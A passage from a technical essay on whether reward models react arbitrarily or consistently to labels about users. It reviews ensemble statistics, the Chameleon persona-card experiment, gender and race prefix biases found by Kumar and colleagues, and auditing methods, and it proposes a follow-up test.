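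On other prompts, disagreement may reflect real differences between people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes ensembles of eight reward models fitted so that the members' votes match the split among human annotators, so disagreement between members is intended. If an ensemble's members were trained on different annotators' labels, opposite reactions on an agnostic pair, such as the blind-date question, could also reflect differences between those annotators.

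The average shift and the spread together give four possible outcomes:

| | Members agree (small spread) | Members disagree (large spread) |
|---|---|---|
| **The ensemble reacts** (average shift clearly not zero) | The members share a reaction. On an invariant pair it is an unjustified bias, and repeating the training would probably reproduce it. On a dependent pair it may be what the user needs. | The members share a tendency, but its strength and perhaps its direction depend on the training run. On an invariant pair there is both a common bias and an arbitrary part. |
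| **The ensemble does not react** (average shift near zero) | The test found no reaction to this label with these two responses. That is the right result on an invariant pair. On a dependent pair it may mean that the members fail to adapt. | Individual members react in opposite directions, and the average hides it. On an invariant pair this is the clearest evidence of arbitrary reactions. |

"Near zero" and "large" need to be judged against a baseline, and as with score gaps, a sensible one is the effect of an ordinary paraphrase that leaves the label unchanged.

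### How many reward models a tester needs

Suppose the label has no consistent effect, and the sign of each member's preference shift is as random as a coin flip. The chance that all *M* members still shift the same way is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{M} = 2^{1-M}$$

If each reward model independently has an equal chance of favoring or penalizing a label, all members of an ensemble will react in the same direction 25% of the time with three members, 6.25% with five and 0.2% with ten. Agreement among three reward models is therefore weak evidence of a shared reaction.

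A single two-to-one split is no more informative. It barely helps a tester distinguish between noise, a shared tendency and arbitrary reactions. If tiny effects of the prompt's wording make each of three members equally likely to shift towards A or B, they will split two to one 75% of the time. If a real shared tendency gives each member an 80% chance of shifting towards A, they will still split 48% of the time. The sizes of the shifts are more useful. If two members shift far towards A, the third shifts equally far towards B, and all three shifts are much larger than those from paraphrasing, noise in the wording is an unlikely explanation.

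Black and colleagues turned the same calculation into a formal procedure for classifiers. Their selective ensemble counts the votes for the two most popular classes and runs a two-sided test of whether a fair coin could have produced the split. If the test can't rule that out at a chosen significance level, the ensemble gives no answer. At the usual 5% level, applied to the signs of preference shifts, five reward models could never establish a shared direction, since even a unanimous vote has a *p*-value of 6.25%. A unanimous vote of six would pass. With ten models, a nine-to-one vote passes (2.1%) and an eight-to-two vote fails (10.9%). On seven datasets, selective ensembles of ten models either agreed with one another on all the test data or withheld an answer on a small share of it, mostly 1% to 5%. The guarantee covers only what most models from the training process would predict, and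 Black and colleagues note that this prediction can be wrong.

Testing more prompts doesn't replace testing more reward models. If a tester runs 200 label swaps on three models, the results are not 200 independent trials, because if one model happened to learn a general preference for warmer answers to women, that preference will affect many of them. More swaps show more precisely how these three models react, but they reveal little about what a fourth training run would have produced, because the sample still has only three training runs.

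### Which accidents an ensemble can reveal

What counts as the shared part depends on how the tester built the ensemble. The causes of a reaction include the seed, the base model and the preference data, so a fuller version of the equation would be

$$\Delta = b + d_{\text{seed}} + d_{\text{base}} + d_{\text{data}}$$

leaving aside ways in which these causes interact. If all members have the same base model and data, the last two terms are the same for every member. They then cancel along with *b*, and only the effect of the seed remains in the spread. Suppose that reward models built on one language model typically shift by +0.6 after some label swap, and those built on another shift by −0.6. Ten seeds of the first would all show a shift near +0.6, and the tester would record a shared reaction. Ten seeds of the second would appear to share the opposite one. Only an ensemble that includes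 both would reveal that the direction depends on the choice of base model.

Jiménez and colleagues make a similar distinction between data uncertainty, which comes from having one sample of data rather than another, and procedural uncertainty, which comes from random elements of training such as the starting weights. They argue that existing methods do not represent both at once. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that ensembles differing only in seed capture the uncertainty due to random optimisation, which seemed to be the larger part of the total. That may not hold for reward models, because members built on the same language model start with almost identical weights. The seed typically affects only the new output layer and random details of training such as the order of the examples, so the members share whatever the base model had already learned.

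Collecting public reward models from different developers adds variety, but less than the number of developers suggests. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) distinguishes arbitrary choices, such as a seed, from conventional ones, which developers make out of habit or convenience. Conventional choices make models from different developers behave alike. If most developers start from the same few language models and train on the same public preference data, their reward models may share an arbitrary behavior that a different convention would have removed. Public models also tend to differ in several respects at once, so when two of them disagree, a tester can't tell whether the base model, the data or the training settings caused the disagreement. Separating these causes requires training reward models that differ in one respect at a time, with several seeds of each.

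### Combining agreement with stability

In September 2026, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, proposed a measure that joins the two kinds of test. It asks whether an ensemble is far from changing its mind about an input and whether its members' predictions survive small changes to that input. For *M* classifiers that each output a probability *f<sub>k</sub>*(*x*), and *S* slightly altered copies *v<sub>j</sub>* of the input, the score is

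$$c(x) = \left|\bar{f}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| - \frac{1}{SM}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\left|f_k(x) - f_k(v_j)\right|$$

The score is the ensemble margin minus the average amount by which altering the input moves a member's prediction. The margin is the distance between the ensemble's average prediction and the decision boundary. The alterations are random noise of a fixed size, added to the numerical representation of the input. If the average prediction is 0.9, the boundary is 0.5, and the alterations move the outputs by 0.05 on average, the score is 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.35. An auditing system accepts predictions that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a human expert.

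The accompanying theorem concerns inputs on which the whole Rashomon set would score at least β. A random ensemble from that set will then score at least β − ε₁ with probability no lower than

$$1 - 2e^{-M\epsilon_1^2/8\epsilon_2^2} - 2e^{-S\epsilon_1^2/8\eta^2\sigma^2} - 2e^{-M\epsilon_1^2/8\eta^2\sigma^2}$$

Here σ is the size of the noise and η limits how fast any model's output can change nearby. The theorem also assumes that every model's prediction is within ε₂ of the set's average on that input. This limits disagreement, so the guarantee is weakest where models conflict most. The guarantee is also very cautious. With ε₁ at 0.01, the value used in the experiments, and ε₂ at 0.05, a tester would need about 740 models to bring just the first exponential term below 5%.

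Much smaller ensembles worked in practice. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tuned the language model BERT with different seeds to recognise paraphrases, kept 100 good versions, and drew 500 random ensembles of each size from them. With a single model, the system failed to send about 40% of the wrong predictions to an expert. With three models it missed about 25%, and with all 100 about 15%. Adding models beyond about ten made little difference. However, larger ensembles also sent more correct predictions to the expert. The score tracked several established measures of multiplicity better than either the margin or the stability term alone.

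Banerjee and colleagues warn that models may agree and still all be wrong. In their own results, for example, the 15% of errors that all 100 models missed were confident, stable mistakes by the ensemble. Because those models differed only in their seeds, the experiment could not show how many of the mistakes a different base model would have avoided.

They leave the extension beyond classification to future work, and using the measure on preference shifts would take several changes. A shift has no upper limit and its neutral point is 0, not ½, so the margin becomes the absolute value of the average shift. The tester would also have to divide each member's shifts by its typical margin first. Paraphrases of the prompt should replace the numerical noise, because reward models with different base models represent text differently and cannot receive the same noise. If Δ<sub>m</sub><sup>(j)</sup>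 is member *m*'s shift after the *j*th paraphrase, the score is

$$c = |\bar{\Delta}| - \frac{1}{SM}\sum_{j=1}^{S}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\Delta_m - \Delta_m^{(j)}\right|$$

The theorem would need a new proof, and even then it would not cover a collection of public reward models, because they are not random draws from one training process.

The score would also mean something different. In the original system, a high score means that a prediction is probably safe to accept. On an invariant pair, it would mean that the reward models share a stable and unjustified reaction. A low score would be ambiguous. Suppose one ensemble of three reward models has shifts of +1, 0 and −1, another has three shifts of zero, and paraphrasing moves every shift by 0.2. Both ensembles score −0.2, although two members of the first react strongly in opposite directions and no member of the second reacts at all. The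 tester has to report the spread of the shifts separately to tell the two ensembles apart.

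## Three public reward models that reacted to the same users in opposite ways

Harry and colleagues reported the opposite score movements from one experiment in a larger study of how people's expressed psychology changes with the situation. To build their dataset, Chameleon, they took three Reddit posts by each of 1,667 people, had GPT-4o answer personality and attitude questionnaires as if it had written each post, and sorted the 5,001 profiles into six types. Distressed-Vulnerable profiles describe someone anxious, cautious and unsure of their own competence, while Driven-Assertive profiles describe someone calm and ambitious.

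For the reward-model test, GPT-4o wrote one response to each of 127 questions without seeing any profile. Seventy-seven questions came from a collection of international opinion surveys ("On the whole, family life suffers when women work full time"). The other 50 were everyday dilemmas written by the researchers ("Should you report a friend who cheated on an exam?"). Three public reward models (ArmoRM, Skywork and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa) then scored each response seven times, once with the question alone and once with each of the six profiles added before the question.

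Each profile was a long card that listed the user's scores on five personality traits with a short description of each, their top three values, several kinds of motivation, and their attitudes to six kinds of risk. It ended with "behavioral guidance" about emotional expression, communication style and how to advise the user on decisions.

Harry and colleagues compared each profile with the no-profile baseline using Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation of the scores. This makes results comparable across models with very different score scales. By convention, a *d* of 0.8 or more is large.

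| Profile on the card | ArmoRM | DeBERTa | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven-Assertive | +0.31 | −1.11 | −1.02 |
| Supportive-Conventional | +0.58 | −0.90 | −1.02 |
| Risk-Seeking-Detached | +0.61 | −1.16 | −1.12 |
| Nonconformist-Skeptical | +0.71 | −0.89 | −1.07 |
| Self-Actualized | +0.77 | −0.91 | −1.09 |
| Distressed-Vulnerable | +0.76 | −1.08 | −1.12 |
| *Average of the six* | +0.62 | −1.01 | −1.07 |
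| *Highest minus lowest* | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Harry and colleagues focus on the distressed user. On their reading, ArmoRM predicts that this user will like the response and Skywork predicts the opposite. They write that the two "cannot both be right" and conclude from this contrast that the reactions are arbitrary. They also warn that a chatbot trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritise vulnerable users, while one trained with Skywork would learn to deprioritise them.

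### A reaction to the card more than to the user

The table gives little reason to single out the distressed user. Skywork lowered its scores almost as much for the calm achiever (−1.02) as for the anxious user (−1.12), and DeBERTa lowered its scores slightly more for the calm achiever. All six cards raised ArmoRM's scores and lowered the other two models' scores. If each *d* measures how far an average lies from the baseline on a common scale, the presence of a card accounts for 99% of the variation among Skywork's seven averages, 92% among DeBERTa's and 69% among ArmoRM's, and differences between the cards account for the rest.

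A proper label swap would exchange one card for another of about the same length. Subtracting one row of the table from another approximates this. Moving from the driven card to the distressed card raises ArmoRM's scores by 0.45, raises DeBERTa's by 0.03 and lowers Skywork's by 0.10. The last two changes are too small to interpret, because each *d* would have a standard error of about 0.13 if the 127 responses per condition were independent. The same responses appear in every condition, so the true error may be smaller, but calculating it requires the individual scores.

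Harry and colleagues noticed the same pattern in chatbots, which they tested in another part of the paper. Adding any profile changed the chatbots' answers by about 21% on a measure of meaning, but the change varied little between profiles (19% to 22%). The paper calls this "shallow persona detection". The description fits Skywork and DeBERTa equally well, although the paper does not apply it to them.

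The experiment had no neutral card, so it cannot separate the effect of a user's psychology from the effect of a long block of unusual text. Skywork's training prompts averaged only 96 tokens (word fragments), and the card alone is almost certainly longer. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the answer that suited a particular user. Accuracy fell when they added up to ten of the user's past queries to the prompt, which they attribute to a mismatch with the models' training data. When a separate model first turned the history into a short list of what the user wanted, accuracy recovered and often exceeded the level without any profile.

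Accuracy in that test depends only on which of two answers scores higher, so the added text must have changed the models' preferences as well as their score levels. The Chameleon cards could also have changed preferences, but each question has only one response, so a preference shift can't be computed.

ArmoRM is the exception, because its scores did vary noticeably between cards. They follow one number on the sample cards closely, the user's neuroticism on a scale from 1 to 5:

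| Profile | Neuroticism on the card | ArmoRM's *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Driven-Assertive | 2.88 | +0.31 |
| Supportive-Conventional | 3.25 | +0.58 |
| Risk-Seeking-Detached | 3.39 | +0.61 |
| Nonconformist-Skeptical | 3.69 | +0.71 |
| Self-Actualized | 4.00 | +0.77 |
| Distressed-Vulnerable | 4.25 | +0.76 |

The correlation is 0.92 for ArmoRM and −0.73 for Skywork, but Skywork's is within a range of only 0.10. This pattern was found after the fact in six data points, and each card has about twenty numbers, so one of them could easily line up by chance. It is still the best hint in the data that ArmoRM reacted to something about the user. It also complicates the labels, because Harry and colleagues describe the Self-Actualized type as psychologically secure, yet their own rule adds a description of high anxiety to any card with a neuroticism score of 3.8 or more. ArmoRM's two highest averages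 may therefore both belong to users whose cards included that description.

### Whether a generic answer deserved the same score

Even a reaction to the user is arbitrary only if the user's needs don't justify it. Harry and colleagues designed the 50 dilemmas so that the appropriate response "genuinely depends on user psychology". For example, an anxious person and a confident one should get different advice about confronting a friend. In Demir and colleagues' terms, these are dependent pairs, or at best agnostic ones, so a change in score may be justified.

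The effects were largest on these questions, as measured by eta squared, the share of the variance in scores that the seven conditions account for.

| | 77 survey questions | 50 dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| DeBERTa | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Skywork | 0.06 | 0.38 |

Harry and colleagues take the larger effects as a sign that the dilemmas are a good diagnostic tool. But the effects may partly reflect correct scoring, which would make them weaker evidence for the tool. GPT-4o wrote its answers without seeing the cards, which contain guidance on how to talk to the user. An answer that ignores guidance in the prompt is a worse answer to that prompt, so a lower score is reasonable.

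If so, DeBERTa and Skywork reacted sensibly and only ArmoRM's reaction needs explaining, since an answer doesn't become more suitable when the prompt adds requirements that it ignores. But this doesn't easily explain why Skywork penalised all six profiles almost equally, because a generic answer is unlikely to suit six such different people equally badly.

The difference between the two question sets may also be partly an artefact of eta squared, which compares the effect of the cards with all other variation in the scores. The survey questions are varied, and some make odd prompts for a chatbot, such as one asking whether there is anywhere near home where "you would be afraid to walk alone at night". If the answers to the survey questions already vary more in score, the same shift produces a smaller eta squared.

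The survey questions are closer to a fair test of invariance, because a balanced answer about consumerism should not depend much on the user's anxiety. ArmoRM barely reacted to the user on these questions. Harry and colleagues report the direction of the effects only for the two sets combined, so it is unclear whether the three models also moved in opposite directions on the survey questions alone.

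### Three models with a partly shared history

The three models differ in almost every way that could matter. Harry and colleagues don't name exact versions, but the DeBERTa model is most likely OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023).

| | ArmoRM | DeBERTa | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Llama-3 8B | DeBERTa-v3-large | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Training | Absolute ratings, then a gate trained on pairs | Choices between answers | Choices between answers |
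| Data | 8 sets of ratings, 10 sets of pairs | 4 sets, including summaries and answers to web questions | About 80,000 pairs |
| Input | Llama 3 chat format | Question and answer as two plain texts | Llama 3.1 chat format |

The three models differ in too many ways for any comparison between them to isolate a cause, and chance alone would usually produce a two-to-one split. DeBERTa is also much less accurate than the others. OpenAssistant's *Reward model trained from human feedback* reports 69% accuracy for it on held-out conversations from Anthropic's preference data and 62% on answers to web questions, where guessing would get 50%.

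ArmoRM and Skywork moved in opposite directions on all six cards. This is surprising because both models come from the Llama 3 family and Skywork learned most of its preferences from ArmoRM. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists 81,973 training pairs, and ArmoRM had labeled which answer was better in 59,539 of them, or 73%. (The Skywork team later removed 4,957 pairs that overlapped with a benchmark, which lowers the share to about 71%.)

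A prompt offset would explain the opposite reactions. ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became the preferred and rejected answers in a pair. Skywork's training used only that order, so Skywork could match ArmoRM's preferences perfectly and still have different offsets on prompts that contain a card. However, half of the ArmoRM-labelled pairs were mathematics problems and only 8% were requests for advice. It is unknown how closely Skywork's preferences match ArmoRM's on personal dilemmas.

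Skywork's developers had already found a problem with ArmoRM's score levels. When they compared scores across parts of the data to select the best pairs, answers from a small Llama model often scored higher than answers from models almost nine times its size. They suspected that ArmoRM's ratings were biased, so they subtracted 0.1 from every score in one part and 0.05 from every score in another. A 0.1 difference is as large as a typical margin between ArmoRM's scores for two answers.

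The input format is another possible cause. The paper describes the input as plain text, with the card first and then the question and response, each preceded by the speaker's name. ArmoRM can't process that text as it stands, because its code (*modeling custom*) searches for the marker that opens the assistant's turn in the Llama 3 format and stops with an error if there is none. In *Special tokens in the vocabulary?*, a user posted the error message. Harry and colleagues must therefore have wrapped the text in another format that the paper doesn't describe.

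The choice could matter a good deal, because ArmoRM is meant to score the assistant's turn. If the card and question went into the user's turn and the response into the assistant's, the model was used as its developers intended. If the whole text went into the user's turn, the assistant's turn would have been empty.

### What survives

The experiment does show that text about the user affects the scores of all three reward models, and that the same text can raise one model's scores while lowering those of a closely related model. A developer who filters answers by a fixed score would therefore keep more answers to users with profiles under ArmoRM and fewer under Skywork, whatever caused the shift.

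The claim about vulnerable users is much weaker because it depends on a contrast between distressed users and others, and only ArmoRM shows a substantial one. The prediction about training doesn't follow, because a shift that applies equally to every answer cancels out in GRPO, and the policy doesn't control which users write to it. Harry and colleagues also suggest that inconsistent rewards may explain why chatbots fail to adapt to users, but a chatbot trained against a single reward model is exposed only to that model's reaction, however much other reward models disagree.

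It is still unclear whether the reactions are arbitrary. The experiment did not vary the seed or any other feature of training on its own, and it used few questions where a reaction would clearly be unjustified.

### A follow-up that would settle it

By early December 2026, no one appeared to have published a replication of the reward-model test or a reply to it. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) reuses the Chameleon data to test how realistically language models simulate people. *Personalized RewardBench* is closer to the original test because it has two answers per question, but it compares prompts with and without a user's history instead of swapping one profile for another.

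A decisive test could keep the six cards and the total of 127 questions and change four things.

1. **Add a neutral card.** It would have the same headings and length as the others, with every score at the population average. Comparing each profile with this card, and not with an empty prompt, removes the effect of having a card at all.
2. **Score two responses per question.** For the 50 dilemmas, one response could be reassuring and the other brisk, with the same advice in both. Harry and colleagues' descriptions already say which users should prefer which: gentle guidance for the distressed type, direct and efficient advice for the driven type. The 77 survey questions could give way to factual ones, each with a correct answer and a subtly wrong one in the same tone. No psychological profile justifies a smaller margin for the correct answer.
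3. **Use each model's own input format**, with the card in the same place every time, and publish the exact text.
4. **Retrain one of the models with six seeds.** Skywork is the natural choice because its base model and its preference data are both public. Six is the smallest number for which a unanimous direction would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The first three changes require no training. With eight conditions (no card, the neutral card and the six profiles) and two responses per question, each model must produce 2,032 scores, or 6,096 for all three. A larger test could sample more responses per question. Demir and colleagues sampled 16 from the policy they were about to train, which shows how a reward model ranks the answers that policy writes. *RMGAP* works in the opposite direction. It starts with four responses in different styles and uses a language model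 to write a realistic user request that favours each one without naming the style.

ArmoRM permits an additional check. RLHFlow's *ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1*, the published model, returns its 19 ratings and the gate's weights separately. If *w* stands for the weights and *q* for the ratings after the verbosity correction, a change from neutral card *n* to profile card *p* splits exactly into two parts:

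$$R(p,y) - R(n,y) = w(n)\cdot[\,q(p,y) - q(n,y)\,] + [\,w(p) - w(n)\,]\cdot q(p,y)$$

The first part comes from changed ratings of the answer, and the second comes from the gate giving some qualities more weight. A tester could also run the cards through the Bradley-Terry reward model that Wang and colleagues took ArmoRM's frozen network from. The two models differ only in their final layers, so if the Bradley-Terry model's scores fall when ArmoRM's rise, the final layers cause the difference in sign.

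If the score gaps disappear against the neutral card, the models were reacting to the card's format. If the gaps remain but the preference shifts are near zero, the models differ in their offsets, which would not affect a policy trained with GRPO. A shift towards reassurance for the distressed user would be a welcome adaptation, and a model that shifted the other way would be wrong about that user. The evidence for arbitrary reactions would be strongest if the retrained Skywork models moved in opposite directions on the factual questions, and by more than they move when the card is paraphrased. If all six moved the same way and ArmoRM moved the other, the seed would not be the cause, and the next step would be to train models that differ only in their base model or only in their data.

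## Consistency checks that change only the label

Harry and colleagues tested public reward models that were already trained. Kumar and colleagues trained their own, so they could change the base model while keeping the preference data the same, and see whether the reaction to a label changed.

### The same answer with a different first sentence

Each of their reward models reads a question and two responses as a single input and scores them twice, once in each order. If the score is higher when response *a*₁ comes first, the model prefers *a*₁, and *M*(*q*, *a*₁, *a*₂) equals 1. Otherwise it equals 0.

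Auto-influence measures which of two sentences the model favours when everything else is the same. The tester takes one response *a*, puts sentence *p*₁ in front of one copy and *p*₂ in front of the other, and counts how often the first copy wins over *n* questions and responses:

$$\omega(p_1, p_2) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(q,a)} M(q,\; p_1 + a,\; p_2 + a) \;-\; \frac{1}{2}$$

A model that ignores the sentences would score about 0. The extremes are −0.5 and 0.5.

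Cross-influence measures whether the sentences can make the model choose a worse answer. Let acc(*p*₁, *p*₂) be the share of comparisons in which the model prefers the better response when *p*₁ precedes the better one and *p*₂ the worse one. The measure is the change from the accuracy with no added sentences:

$$\alpha(p_1, p_2) = \text{acc}(p_1, p_2) - \text{acc}(\varnothing, \varnothing)$$

The main case is a reward model built on Meta's Llama 2 7B and trained on comments from a Reddit legal advice forum, with upvotes deciding which comment counts as better. Without added sentences, the model picked the better comment 79% of the time. When it compared two copies of the same comment, the copy beginning "I am a woman." scored higher than the unaltered copy 98.8% of the time and higher than the copy beginning "I am a man." 90.5% of the time. The copy beginning "I am black." scored higher than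 the unaltered copy 99.4% of the time and higher than the copy beginning "I am white." 79.4% of the time.

The sentences also changed which of two different comments won. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| In front of the better comment | Nothing in front of the worse | "I am a man." in front of the worse | "I am a woman." in front of the worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −3.7 | −18.0 |
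| "I am a man." | +1.6 | −0.4 | −9.2 |
| "I am a woman." | +9.0 | +5.8 | −0.1 |

The win rate of 98.8% shows that the preference is consistent but not that it is strong, since even a tiny bonus for the sentence would decide nearly every comparison between otherwise identical comments. The drop of 18 points shows that the bonus was large enough to overturn almost a quarter of the comparisons that the model had ranked correctly. On a forum about human resources, the same base model was right only 47% of the time, worse than chance, when the better comment began "I am a man." and the worse one began "I am a woman."

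Much of the effect comes from including a sentence at all, since "I am a man." also beat no sentence 93% of the time. A fairer label swap compares the two sentences with each other, just as a fairer test of a psychological profile compares it with a neutral card.

These results are limited evidence about how reward models treat users, because the sentence was added to the response, not the prompt. In front of a piece of legal advice, "I am a woman." seems to describe the person giving the advice, not the person asking for it. A reward model that favours advice from women might still treat women and men who ask for advice the same. The closest match to a user label is the case where both comments begin with the same sentence, since a label in the prompt is also common to both responses. In that case, each of the five gender and race sentences changed accuracy on legal advice by less than half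 a percentage point. This is only weak evidence of invariance, because reversals in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and margins can shrink without changing a ranking. Demir and colleagues tested the effect of user labels directly, by changing the label in the prompt and scoring the same response under both versions.

### Changing the base model but not the data

Kumar and colleagues repeated the legal-advice training with seven base models, from 350 million to 13 billion parameters. The average absolute value of ω for the gender sentences ranged from 0.36 to 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5. The paper also reports signed results for every model except the smallest, which was too inaccurate.

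The researchers also tested the language models before reward training. They gave each model the same kind of comparison, ended the prompt with "the better response is Response", and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next word. Each model had a different pattern of preferences. For example, Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "I am white." to "I am hispanic.", while Falcon-7B preferred the reverse.

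Most of these differences disappeared after reward training on forum data. Across four Reddit forums, all six reward models preferred "I am a woman." to both alternatives, and they usually preferred "I am black." to the other racial sentences. Training on Anthropic's preference data, in which chatbots wrote the responses, produced a different shared pattern.

| Training data | Gender sentences, most preferred first | Race sentences, most preferred first |
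|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | woman, then man or no sentence | black, hispanic, white, no sentence |
| Anthropic's data | no sentence, woman, man (the last two close) | no sentence and white about equal, hispanic, black |

The racial orders are general trends with exceptions, particularly in Anthropic's data.

In this case, an ensemble can agree on a reaction that still depends on an accident of training. If a tester had built an ensemble from the six forum-trained reward models and compared "I am a woman." with no sentence, all six would have favoured the sentence. That is just enough agreement for statistical significance, so the tester would have had good reason to expect a seventh base model to react the same way. But the direction of the reaction depended on the developers' choice of preference data, and an ensemble that included models trained on Anthropic's data would have revealed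 the conflict.

Even that larger ensemble might have missed the preference for women over men, because both kinds of data produced it, though Anthropic's data did so more weakly. The preference for "I am black." over "I am white." would have been easier to detect because it reversed between the two kinds of data.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that a first-person statement looks unnatural in front of text that a chatbot wrote but looks like an ordinary comment in a forum. This could explain why models trained on the two kinds of data respond so differently when the statement is absent. They do not explain why the forum models favoured women and black people, and they note that this preference contradicts well-documented biases in favour of men and white people.

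The convergence seems to conflict with *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, which found that differences between Llama and Gemma reward models survived training on the same preference data. Both findings can be true if the base model matters most where the preference data provide little guidance. People often describe themselves in forum comments, so the models may have learned how to react to such descriptions directly from the Reddit data. Neither study tested this explanation.

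The effect of the random seed is also unknown, because the paper reports no repeated training runs with different seeds. The six models shared an input template as well as their data, and the template may have contributed to their agreement. The comparison with the untrained models is only approximate, because the researchers measured them with a different prompt.

### How a dataset can teach an accidental reaction

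Some accidents in a dataset come from the way its creators recruited people. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained reward models on 25 random subsets of each of two preference datasets. Any given comparison was in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five. They could therefore calculate how much a reward model gained from having seen a comparison before:

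$$\text{memorisation} = \mathbb{E}[\,p(\text{correct}) \mid \text{seen}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,p(\text{correct}) \mid \text{not seen}\,]$$

In one dataset, reward models did much worse on unseen comparisons from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these users and the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. Nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which the dataset's creators ran to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models used cues in the prompts and responses to memorise this group's preferences, instead of learning something that carried over to new members.

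These models were never given a label stating the user's education, so the result is not a reaction to a label. It shows that a reward model can pick up traces of how a dataset was assembled. The method would also work for label swaps if a tester ran the same swap on all 25 reward models. The spread of their preference shifts would show how much the reaction depends on which users happened to be in the training data.

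### Training the reaction away

Kumar and colleagues tried to remove the bias by adding copies of the training comparisons. For each comparison, they drew three random pairs of sentences, such as "I am a man." for the better response and "I am a woman." for the worse one, and left the human judgment unchanged.

This works because the Bradley-Terry loss penalizes reacting to information that doesn't predict the winner. In an invented example, the better response leads by 1.5, and the reward model gives a bonus of 0.7 to whichever response begins "I am a woman." If that sentence is assigned at random, the margin is 2.2 half the time and 0.8 the other half, and the average loss is 0.24. Without the bonus, the margin is always 1.5 and the loss is 0.20. The average loss is higher with the bonus because the loss curve bends upwards, so reducing the margin by 0.7 raises the loss more than increasing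 it by 0.7 lowers it.

They tested the remedy on Llama 2 7B. The sentences had much less effect on accuracy after the extra training, and accuracy on ordinary comparisons hardly changed. The preferences between "man" and "woman", and among the racial sentences, fell to nearly zero. Models trained only on racial sentences also reacted less to gender sentences, though they still reacted more than models trained on gender sentences.

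One reaction remained in the retrained models, which clearly preferred responses with no added sentence. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as an ability to tell necessary text from extraneous text. But random assignment gives the model no reason to prefer either kind of response, so this is also a reaction to labels that the training failed to remove. The retraining would therefore not be enough for a developer who wanted the reward model to treat users the same whether or not they describe themselves.

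Applying the remedy to user labels would require a different set of copies, in which each comparison appears under several labels with the same winner, and the label is in the prompt above both responses. The margin under every label would then have to fit the same judgments, which should reduce preference shifts. It would not fix the prompt offsets, since the loss still ignores them. It would also do harm on dependent pairs, because Kumar and colleagues explicitly assume that the added sentences don't change what people prefer, and that assumption is false for a request for notable women filmmakers.

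### Separating a reaction from noise

A tester who tries many labels will find some apparent reactions by chance. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of statistical tests for this problem. The tests start with the probability that the reward model assigns to the better response, calculated from the margin with the Bradley-Terry formula. For example, if a change to the rice prompt shrinks the margin from 1.5 to 0.8, this probability drops from 0.82 to 0.69, a difference of 0.13.

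For *N* comparisons with differences *D*₁ to *D<sub>N</sub>*, the effect size and test statistic are

$$\hat{e} = \frac{\bar{D}}{\text{std}(D)}, \qquad \hat{t} = \frac{\bar{D}}{\text{std}(D)/\sqrt{N}}$$

If the change to the prompt has no systematic effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The method therefore flips the signs of the differences at random, recalculates the test statistic, and repeats this *B* times. If *c* of the random versions give a statistic at least as large as the real one, the *p*-value is

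$$\hat{p} = \frac{c + 1}{B + 1}$$

A reward model fails only if the *p*-value is below the significance level and the effect size is above a tolerance the tester chose. The second condition matters because, with enough prompts, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

An audit of many user labels would also need to correct for the number of tests. With ten independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Zang and colleagues adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags. In the standard version with ten tests, the tester sorts the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares them in order with 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% and so on up to 5%, finds the last one within its limit, and flags it and all the smaller ones. The adapted version sets looser limits for types of change that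 more often have real effects.

The tests used noise and changes of style, not user labels. Five tests changed the prompt, including with typos and odd spacing, and five changed the responses, including with synonyms and translation. The closest to a user label was a random, meaningless Twitter username added to the end of the prompt. On chat questions, it significantly lowered 12 of 26 reward models' confidence in the better response. The effect size was 0.27 for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B and a non-significant 0.06 for ArmoRM.

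Adding a name lowered those 12 reward models' confidence in the right answer, even though the name gave no information about the user. A tester who uses first names as labels should therefore compare one name with another, or with a random username, rather than with a prompt that has no name.

The method would need two changes to detect arbitrary reactions to labels. First, it would need a two-sided test. It looks only for a drop in confidence in the better response, but a user label may move the preference either way, and when one answer is reassuring and the other brisk, neither may be better. Second, it would need to prevent reactions in opposite directions from cancelling out, which can happen because it averages over all the comparisons.

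In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person shown. VQAScore, a reward model for image generators, ranked images of white people above images of black people when the accompanying description was positive, and below them when it was negative. Averaging over both kinds of description could make the bias look small or disappear. These labels describe the person in the picture, not the user, but a reward model for text could react to user labels in the same way, for example by favouring bold advice on money and cautious advice on health when the user is a man.

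The *p*-value also concerns only how the same reward model would react to other prompts of the same kind, so it can't replace an ensemble.

Zang and colleagues tested whether their measure predicts the outcome of reinforcement learning. They chose five reward models with low risk scores and five with high ones, and used each to train two policies with PPO, one on clean data and one on data with the noise and style changes. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' answers and was told to ignore style. When the reward model had a higher risk score, the policy trained on noisy data tended to do worse against its clean counterpart, with a rank correlation of −0.88. However, choosing reward models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation easier to obtain, and noise in the data may affect a policy differently from a statement about the user.

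### Attributes that cannot be swapped cleanly

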